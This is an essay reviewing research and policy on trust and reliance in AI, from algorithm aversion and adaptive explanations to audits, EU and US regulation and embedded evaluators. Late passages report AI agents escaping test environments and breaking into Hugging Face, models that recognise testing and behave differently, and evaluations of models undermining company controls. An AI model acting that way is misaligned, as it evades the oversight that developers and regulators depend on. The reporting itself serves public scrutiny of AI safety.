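Circumstances can also change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they trust it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected reliance on AI but not trust in it. Similarly, a tired user may accept an answer she would have checked in the morning, even though her opinion of the app has not changed.

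*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap between trust and reliance. The study interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some wrong and some mislabelled. The students thought highly of teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, because they feared looking incompetent. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it heavily, since it was always available and nobody would judge them. One called it "terrible at math" but also said it was the only option when stuck at two in the morning. Eight volunteers from one field cannot show how common this is, and the study relied on students' accounts of their habits rather than observation. Still, the interviews suggest that people may over-rely on AI they distrust because they can use it at any hour without being judged.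 A trust questionnaire would miss this cause, and a warning about errors would only repeat what these students already believed.

These findings are a strong reason not to treat a trust score as proof that a design works, but a weaker reason to stop measuring trust. Scharowski and colleagues regard attitudes as one of several influences on behaviour and suggest measuring both. If patients ignore a good symptom checker, the design team needs to know whether patients doubt its advice or find it slow, because the remedies differ.

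### Designing for what users want to do

In *Designing AI for Appropriation Will Calibrate Trust*, Zhang, Liu and Butz (2023) propose changing what a system offers before trying to adjust people's trust in it. They consider trust calibration fragile because trust depends on personality, expertise, first impressions, the wording of explanations and even what people call the system. They add that clinicians and pilots often lack the time or desire to decide afresh whether to trust each output. They instead propose designing for appropriation, which means letting people use a system for their own purposes, including ones the designer did not foresee.

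They criticize tools that give users a finished answer they can only accept or reject. Social workers screening reports of child maltreatment had to use one such tool. They might know about family relationships missing from the tool's data, but they had no good way to combine that knowledge with its assessment. In another project, a sales team received accurate predictions about customers but could not fit them into its own reasoning, and the project failed.

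Zhang and colleagues prefer tools that help with the steps towards an answer. One tool lets pathologists search for past images that resemble a patient's, and choose what kind of resemblance matters. Another points out noteworthy conditions at nearby airports throughout a flight, so that pilots already understand their options if an emergency occurs. The research tool Elicit answers questions about each scientific paper, such as how many participants a study had, rather than giving the paper a single trustworthiness score. It links each answer to the relevant place in the paper and lets users add their own questions. Zhang and colleagues expect people who work this way to discover a system's strengths and weaknesses as they go, and so develop suitable trust as a side effect.

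Their position paper supports this expectation with examples but does not compare the two kinds of tool. The pilots wanted recommendations as well as continuous hints. Active involvement also does not guarantee good judgement. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI adviser were considerably more persuasive than one-line hints, even though students in a conversation could question the adviser and test its reasoning. But that adviser was arguing for a finished answer, which Zhang and colleagues want designers to avoid, so the experiment is only an indirect test of their proposal.

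The proposal also suits some users better than others. A pathologist knows what to look for in an old image, but the woman with chest pain lacks the knowledge to assemble a diagnosis from parts and may need to hear at once that she should call an ambulance. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people will still have to judge when to rely on a system. Their approach helps with that judgment mainly when a small piece of work is easier for the user to check than a complete answer.

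### Relying without a choice, and never trying

Measuring only reliance also creates problems. People sometimes rely on what they distrust because they have no alternative, as Baier's shoppers did. The social workers had to use their tool whatever they thought of it, and the student working at two in the morning had nobody else to ask. High usage figures would hide both complaints. Even if the tool were accurate enough to justify such use, the reliance would be warranted only if it would fall when the evidence got worse, and people without a choice cannot easily reduce it.

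A designer who wants to help students may have to improve the alternatives to the AI. Pal and colleagues suggest that a study assistant could draft questions for a student to take to a teaching assistant, or help her post them anonymously. They also suggest leaving deliberate gaps in the AI's answers so that students have to consult someone. Those gaps might work during office hours, but at night they would only leave the student with a worse answer.

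The other objection is that attitudes affect whether people open a tool at all, and someone who never opens a symptom checker cannot benefit from a screen that shows when to follow it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, cites research in which trust made people more willing to adopt conversational agents, and other research in which it predicted over-reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system completely, without improving their decisions.

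Trust may also affect the quality of the advice. Hatherley notes that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to disclose sensitive information and to follow treatment. If the same holds for apps, a patient who distrusts one might leave out an embarrassing symptom and receive worse advice. Designers have good reason to care about users' attitudes, which affect who uses a system and what they tell it. But they can address these attitudes as causes of good or bad use without making a high trust score the goal.

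### One feature designed twice

Suppose a team adds sources to a symptom checker that tells people with chest pain either to seek care now or to wait. If the goal is to raise trust, the simplest design puts "Based on 14 medical sources" under the advice, beside the logos of well-known hospitals and journals. The team asks testers to rate their trust before and after the change, and releases the feature if the average rating rises. The rating could well rise even if the sources were irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinize chatbot answers, cites one experiment in which citations increased trust even though they gave weak support, and another suggesting that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers.

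If the brief is to improve reliance, the team might borrow from Elicit. The screen lists the few claims the advice depends on, shows the passage that supports each one, and marks any for which the app found no support. It also states whether the guidance covers someone of the user's age. To evaluate this version, the team gives testers a mix of right and wrong advice and counts how often they follow each. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews several competing ways to turn such counts into a score. Testers should also have another option, such as a nurse's telephone line, so that following the app reflects a judgement rather than a lack of choice.

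The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Screen built to raise trust | Screen built to improve reliance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A count of sources and a row of logos | Each claim with its supporting passage, or a note that there is none |
| Main measure of success | Average trust rating | How often users follow right and wrong advice |
| Trust rating out of 7 (previously 4.5) | 5.2 | 4.3 |
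| Right advice followed (previously 80%) | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong advice followed (previously 75%) | 88% | 50% |

A team that looked only at the trust rating would choose the first screen, which made people more willing to follow all advice, over the second, which mainly helped them reject bad advice. If the app were right half the time, and users who rejected its advice did the opposite, 51% would decide correctly with the first screen and 66% with the second.

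The comparison changes if the app is right nine times in ten. The first screen would then lead to correct decisions in about 82% of cases and the second in about 79%. In 1,000 consultations, the second screen would prevent 38 people from following wrong advice but lead 72 more to ignore right advice. The second screen would be the better choice only if following wrong advice did, on average, nearly twice as much harm as ignoring right advice.

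## Raising trust where a good system is underused

People who ignore a system that is right nine times in ten usually do worse as a result. Some researchers, companies and governments conclude that people trust such systems too little and that designers should raise their trust. Their best-known evidence comes from experiments in which people chose not to use a forecaster they had just seen outperform them.

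### Rejecting the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this behaviour in *Algorithm Aversion*. By "algorithm" they mean any evidence-based forecasting formula, including simple statistical models. They cite a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well real former students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Before the main task, some participants practised on 15 students and learned the right answers, some saw how the model did on 15 students, some did both, and a control group did neither. Each participant then chose whether to be paid according to their own forecasts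 or the model's for ten more students.

People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, although it would have earned them more ($1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts). The same thing happened when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when participants chose between the model and another person. Of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. That difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

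People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but their confidence in the human mostly didn't change after they saw the human make larger ones. Dietvorst and his co-authors compare this to a driver who excuses her own bad choice of route but stops using her GPS after it makes the same mistake. But their participants had seen 10 or 15 forecasts, so the experiments do not establish that a single error is enough to have this effect.

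The loss of confidence may have been reasonable. The researchers had described the admissions model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", but its forecasts were wrong by 23 percentiles on average. The participants' mistake was in how they compared the model with people. Their own forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles, yet most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human's forecasts. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that inflated initial expectations may explain why people give up on algorithms after errors. If so, a company could prevent some of this aversion by promising less, which would mean lowering users' initial trust.

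### How common the aversion is

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and told them that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. Participants did not favour the answers attributed to economists. This is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but it does not test Dietvorst's finding about errors, because participants had not seen the chatbots make mistakes.

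Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion depends strongly on context, changes quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. MIT Sloan describes another analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI for tasks where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales. Much of what looks like prejudice against algorithms may therefore be a judgement about their ability, which better information could correct if it is wrong.

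People do reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study could not distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

### Trust as a condition of adoption

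Whatever its cause, underuse can be expensive. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his co-authors cite a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. (Better-run firms may be more likely to do both.)

Governments apply the argument to whole economies. The January 2026 progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* says national success depends on people having "the confidence this technology is safe". *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for former prime minister Tony Blair's think tank, is subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption". It warns, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, that a lack of trust will undermine the government's growth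 plans and leave disadvantaged groups behind.

Surveys find low trust in AI, but they also show that people use it without trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), produced with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% of respondents used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

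Trust may still affect which tasks people are willing to give to AI. But a figure of 46% cannot show that people trust AI too little, because the right level of trust depends on how reliable each system is for each task. The British report calls for something more defensible than trust in general. Making a technology safe can give people confidence in its safety, and the report describes a scheme for testing AI in real-world settings while managing the risks.

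### An assistant that responds to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, propose an assistant that gives reasons for its advice when a user trusts it very little and reasons to doubt its advice when she trusts it a great deal. They tested the idea on laypeople answering school science questions and on doctors diagnosing written cases. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, she answered on her own, saw the assistant's answer and how confident it was, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated her trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

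Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant so that the researchers could control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time and had accurate confidence figures. A second version, which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time and overconfident. The researchers measured rates of under-reliance and over-reliance only when a participant's first answer differed from the assistant's.

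Doctors' trust predicted both kinds of error. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They adopted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

In the first test of the adaptive assistant, a participant whose latest rating was 4 or less saw a short explanation in favour of the assistant's answer, written by the language model GPT-4o. At these moments of low trust, under-reliance was 13% to 31% lower than in a group that saw no explanations, and final decisions were 10% to 19% more accurate. Total inappropriate reliance, which is the rate of under-reliance plus the rate of over-reliance, was 9% to 38% lower, and the researchers quote the 38% in their summary. Showing the explanations on every problem worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect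 that people who always saw explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them.

In the second test, participants whose latest trust rating was 9 or 10 saw a counter-explanation, in which the assistant kept to its answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Over-reliance at these moments fell by 10% to 23%, and decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate. In a further experiment, the assistant gave one kind of explanation or the other, depending on the user's trust, and the benefits were cumulative.

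The researchers then tried delays without any explanation, using only the science questions and the more accurate assistant. When trust was low, participants saw the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer appeared, although the assistant did no extra reasoning. This did not help. When trust was high, participants saw the answer but had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision, which reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

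Finally, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulation with a real language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and gave it science questions. People rejected 44.4% of correct answers when their trust was low, down from 65.1%, and adopted 42.4% of wrong answers when their trust was high, down from 56.4%.

These results all come from small groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and a few people with extreme trust ratings supplied many of the cases. When the researchers calculated results per person, counting only people with at least three relevant cases, most groups had fewer than ten members. Participants shown a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide. The paper describes no such wait for the group without explanations, so some of the benefit may have come from extra time to think.

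A commercial product would also need to measure how much each user trusts it. The researchers tried to estimate this from the record of previous problems. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with the users' own ratings (0.51), and no method was good at detecting very low or very high trust, so a real assistant might have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

It is also doubtful that these participants were underusing a good system. Laypeople answered 67% of the science questions correctly without help, slightly more than the overconfident assistant's 64%. Each question had two options, so if people and assistant made their mistakes independently, the assistant would have been right in about 47% of disagreements, and always keeping one's own answer would have worked slightly better than always switching. The doctors, at 74%, were also slightly more accurate than their assistant.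 Low trust was reasonable in both cases, yet the study counts every rejection of a correct answer as under-reliance. The explanations probably helped by making people examine individual answers more closely, rather than by correcting an unfairly low opinion of the assistant.

### Whether one-sided explanations steer people

The way the researchers produced the explanations is concerning. They instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing case for each possible diagnosis "even if you don't believe" it was the correct one. A sceptical doctor who received a wrong diagnosis would therefore have seen a persuasive argument for it. For counter-explanations, they told GPT-4o to give reasons for doubt even if it considered the answer correct. Which side of the argument a user saw depended on her state of mind, regardless of how strong the evidence was, and she could not know that the assistant had left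 out the other side. This steers her, even if it improves her decisions on average.

Srinivasan and Thomason reply that they want to help users whose trust is interfering with their reasoning, not push anyone into a particular decision. They reject any use of the method that misrepresents what an AI system believes, and they advise designers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A user who knows that the assistant gives only favourable reasons when she is sceptical can take them less seriously. But she would also need to know that a language model wrote those reasons on request, and she would not learn that from a notice about trust modelling. Disclosure might also reduce the method's benefits, but the experiments did not test this.

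In the setting where total inappropriate reliance fell by 38%, under-reliance fell by at most 31%. The total is the sum of under-reliance and over-reliance, so over-reliance must have fallen too. That means people who saw arguments for the assistant's answers adopted fewer of its wrong ones, perhaps because a case for a wrong answer often looks weak once someone reads it carefully. The effect depends on users noticing weak arguments, and a more persuasive model might write fewer of them.

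The experiment with Llama used a more honest method. The model worked through each question ten times, and the assistant recommended the most frequent answer. When trust was low, users saw the reasoning from one of the attempts that had reached that answer. When trust was high, they saw reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer. These counter-explanations appeared only when the model's attempts conflicted, which is a sign that its answer may be unreliable. The method still hid conflicting reasoning from sceptical users, but a designer could fix that by showing them the reasoning for both answers.

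### A rule for raising trust

A company can raise trust by improving its system, for example by retraining a symptom checker so that it misses fewer heart attacks. It can also show users true evidence about the current system, such as how its error rate compares with that of people doing the same task. Or it can change users' impressions without doing either, by using a reassuring voice or a false message that the AI is thinking.

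An improvement does little for trust until users know about it, so they usually need evidence of it. But accurate evidence can also lower trust, as it did among the forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments. Antoniou cites a study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, though they still used it too little. The format of the evidence may explain part of the difference. Someone who watches 15 forecasts miss has to work out that her own would have missed by more. A table of both average errors would show her this directly.

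Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition of warranted trust suggests that a measure which raises trust is acceptable only if it would have lowered trust in a worse system. This rule is an inference from their definition; they do not propose it themselves.

Publishing a system's accuracy shows how the rule works and where it needs more precision. Suppose a symptom checker is right 85% of the time, but a user expects it to be right only 70% of the time. Seeing the true figure should raise her trust. If the app were right only 50% of the time, the true figure would lower it. But if the app were right 75% of the time, the figure would still properly raise her trust, even though the app would be worse than the real one. "Worse" therefore has to mean worse than the user already believed. The company must also have been willing to publish a bad figure. If it would have withheld a 50% result, its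 users could never have lost trust, and publishing the figure fails the rule.

The rule also has to apply to the property that the measure addresses. Suppose a patient avoids a good app because she wrongly believes that it sells her data, and the company corrects her. The correction would have raised her trust just as much if the app's medical advice had been poor, so the rule would wrongly forbid it if "worse" meant less accurate. If "worse" refers to privacy, the correction passes, because an honest statement from a company that did sell data would have lowered her trust.

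The sham "AI is thinking" message clearly fails, since a company could add it to any system. Supporting explanations are harder to judge. Srinivasan and Thomason came close to testing them directly, because laypeople in their study used both a better and a worse assistant. Participants reported low trust most often with the worse one, as they should have. The explanations also brought their largest improvements with the worse assistant, although GPT-4o's instructions for writing them ignored how reliable the assistant was. By the rule, a designer should not raise trust in a system with explanations written to order, even though these explanations led to better decisions.

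The conflict arises because the rule is about trust in a system, while the explanations helped people judge individual answers. A team that uses explanations to win over sceptical users should therefore count how often those users follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, as it would for any other feature meant to improve reliance.

### When distrust is not the cause

Raising trust cannot help people who already trust a system but avoid it for other reasons. In their second experiment, Dietvorst and his co-authors varied how accurate a forecast had to be to earn money. Participants with an easier target were less likely to choose the model. They were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise argues that people who overestimate their own competence may fail to rely on AI appropriately.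 A designer could show such users their own past accuracy instead of trying to raise their trust in the system.

Employees may also gain from ignoring good advice. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) presents an economic model in which workers make forecasts with an algorithm's help, and others judge their ability by whether they follow it. Low-skilled workers would do best to follow it, but they sometimes override it to protect their reputations. Such workers may know that the algorithm is better than they are. Redesigning the interface would not remove their incentive to override it, so their employer would have to change how it judges them.

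Giving people some control can also increase use. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2018 study in a new form with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Everyone learned that the model was wrong by 80 bicycles on average. The model was chosen by 51.1% of participants when they had to use its predictions unchanged or do without them, and by 73.9% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Being able to adjust the predictions also reduced the average error from 128 bicycles to 110. Charts that explained how the model worked had no clear effect on use, with 63.9% of people choosing the model with the charts and 60.2% without them.

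The option to adjust gave people no new information about the model's accuracy, so it would probably have attracted them to a poor model as well. It suits a system that has already been shown to perform well. Adjustments can also make predictions less accurate. A third group saw every prediction and could change it freely, and their average error was 100 bicycles, still worse than the model on its own. However, 68 participants beat the model, and all but one of them had been able to see its predictions.

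### Who gains from more trust

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) write that consumers who avoid algorithmic advice harm both themselves and marketers, whose products go unused. That is true when the product is good, but consumers are better off avoiding a poor one. The company loses sales either way, so it has a reason to call the problem a lack of trust even when the product is poor. A claim that people underuse a product therefore needs evidence that they would do better with it than with what they use now.

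Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance, because it could be liable for the consequences. A company without that worry could keep the explanations in their method that win over sceptical users and leave out the counter-explanations and pauses that restrain enthusiastic ones. Users could not tell, because each would see only her own version of the screen.

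To show good faith, companies could apply the procedure of Jacovi and colleagues to their own trust-raising features and publish the results. The worse system in the comparison could be an older version of the product that makes more mistakes. If a feature raised trust equally in both versions, it would be promoting the product whether or not the product worked.

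## Putting the grounds for reliance in institutions

A company that published such a comparison would still be testing its own product, and hardly any patients could repeat the test. Some researchers and legislators conclude that the grounds for reliance should come from outside the company and not depend on the user's own judgement. Airline passengers, for example, rely on the mechanics who sign off repairs, the inspectors who can ground an aircraft and the investigators who publish the causes of crashes, rather than inspecting the engines themselves.

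On this view, someone who consults a symptom checker should be in the same position as the passenger. Audits, certification, law and liability should either give her good grounds for relying on the app or keep it off the market. This fits the working definition of warranted reliance, under which others may hold the evidence for her.

### Trust in the rules around AI

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, make the case on behalf of people who never chose to use AI. They start from a common model in which a person forms a belief about a system's trustworthiness, decides to accept the risk and then acts. Members of the public have trouble at every step. They lack the expertise to judge a model, often do not know that they are dealing with one, and may not understand the risks. Often they also have no choice. For example, a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with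 AI cannot refuse the software without losing the flat. Since such people cannot switch to another product, their distrust puts no commercial pressure on developers to improve.

According to Knowles and Richards, the public can judge whether society has AI under control. They call this trust in "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules organizations must follow and the resources for enforcing them. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they hold that an institution needs recognizable signs, norms that it visibly upholds, and the power to enforce them. Medicine has all three. A white coat identifies the doctor, the profession sets standards of conduct, and medical boards can revoke the licenses of doctors who violate them, so a patient can trust a doctor she has never met. In 2021, AI had many published ethical principles but little agreement on how to apply them, and existing laws were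 hard to enforce against systems that few people could understand.

Knowles and Richards think documents could supply much of what is missing. Developers already write up how they tested a model, what data they trained it on and what they intend it for. Some researchers compare these documents to nutrition labels, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret them, and want developers to write them for expert auditors. The auditors would need an agreed set of statistics as evidence of properties such as fairness, and a record of past decisions, like case law, so that they judge similar systems consistently. Members of the public could still challenge a system in court. Without auditors, Knowles and Richards warn, the documents could become one more set of terms and conditions that people accept without reading.

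They even suggest that explaining a model's workings to the public would reduce trust, because it implies that individuals have to check the model themselves. This follows from their theory, but they do not test it. It is also less convincing for the woman with chest pain than for the tenant. She chose the app, and she has to decide within minutes whether to follow its advice. Regulators can remove the worst apps before she sees them, but they cannot make that decision for her.

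Trust in an institution can be as unwarranted as trust in a polished interface. If a regulator approves every app, its approval reassures people but doesn't help them tell good apps from bad ones. By the causal test, a patient's trust in a certified app is warranted only if a worse app would have been denied a certificate or lost it. Knowles and Richards accept a similar condition, since they say that certificates help only when backed by a genuine audit.

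### Reliability, safety culture and oversight

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that reliability should come from technical practices, safety from the way managers run an organization, and trust from independent oversight. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, lists examples of each. Engineers validate the system, test it for bias and keep audit trails. Managers commit publicly to safety, collect reports of near misses and set up internal review boards. Outside auditors, standards bodies, insurers and regulators examine the result.

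At a company that makes a symptom checker, the audit trail would be a log of what the app told each patient. A near miss might be a case where the app advised a man to stay at home, but he went to hospital anyway and was found to be having a heart attack. A manager who encourages staff to report such cases can correct the app before somebody dies. The outside auditor needs both the log and the near-miss reports, because without them she would have little to examine except the company's own account.

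Shneiderman compares AI with lifts, cameras, powered wheelchairs and medical devices, whose users know when they are reliable and safe. The comparison is too favourable to AI, because these technologies are mature. A lift does one job and changes little between yearly inspections, whereas a chatbot does thousands of jobs and its developer may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

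### What an audit has to establish

Suppose an auditor gives version 4 of a symptom checker 100 written cases of heart attack, and the app sends 90 of the patients to hospital. Allowing for chance, its true rate on such cases probably lies between about 83% and 94%. This result alone doesn't justify relying on the app for chest pain, because an app that sent everybody to hospital would have scored 100%. The auditor also has to include cases of pulled muscles and indigestion, and count how many of those patients the app sends to hospital unnecessarily.

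The woman at home needs more than a sound test. Her phone must be running version 4 or a very similar version. The test's written cases must resemble what she types, which may be vaguer and leave out the symptom that matters. The auditor must have been free to publish a bad result. She must also receive the finding in a form she can use, because a badge that reads "independently audited" could refer to the app's data security.

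In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more as the test widens from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together. A symptom checker with a fixed list of questions is therefore much easier to audit than a general chatbot that someone asks about chest pain.

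Choosing which version of a model to test is a problem even for specialists with good access. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst failures happen earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that risk often depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. The first two points concern accidents inside AI companies more than bad advice to patients, but the third affects any audit that relies on how a model behaves in tests.

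### Laws and enforcement by December 2026

European regulators have the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots and many other products), restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on these models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

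In early November the European Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said that information requests were the usual first step and that investigations were possible.

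An inspectorate that learns of accidents from newspapers does not yet have the evidence it is supposed to hold for the public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which several organizations, researchers and members of the European Parliament say the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market.

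EU rules for particular uses of AI would matter more to the woman with chest pain, but they take effect later. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly. From 2 December 2027, similar duties will cover AI that assesses risk and sets prices in health insurance. Paaßen and colleagues worried about this use, and a law can impose duties on the insurer as well as requirements on the software.

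Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring audits. Under Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow it, starting on 1 January 2028. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, while the public will see redacted summaries. The audit duty applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

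TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would ask private firms to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. A sponsor of the bill replied that specialist firms and large accountancy firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. His reply shows that auditors exist, but not that two of them would reach the same verdict. The audits also cover less than many readers of a summary might assume, because the frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons. A developer could follow its framework fully and still sell a chatbot that gives poor advice about chest pain. Jon Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton School, calls such requirements "foundational safeguards" in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), and says they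 should not be the upper limit of accountability.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must join a state register from 2029. SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of auditors with state credentials. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have financial interests that could impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. Companies have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because it can reduce their legal liability. On 18 September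 the governor ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year.

A third Californian law, SB 1119, applies more directly to a product that people use. Signed on 10 September, it requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A parent could learn more about a particular chatbot from such an audit than from one that checks whether its developer guards against biological weapons.

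The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. These are roughly the layers that Shneiderman proposed, but without a regulator. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), quotes the president describing it as "self-policing". A federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

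The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says companies should develop technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Whether that trust would be warranted depends on how the auditors work and what they may publish, and the accord leaves both to the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

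Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began on 15 October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six evaluators can use most of the systems available to the company's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing what they cover.

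Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" examined a model therefore needs to know the terms they worked under.

OpenAI announced arrangements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will help find and correct faults during training. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the work is useful but closer to engineering support than to an audit.

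Critics say these terms fall short of the pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

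Apollo did secure the right to describe its own limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi that welcomes the programme but judges it weaker than the pledge, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete and can give the conclusions less weight.

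### Whether auditors can be independent

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners that financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators and negotiate what they may see. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing risks losing access next year, and other evaluators will notice if that happens.

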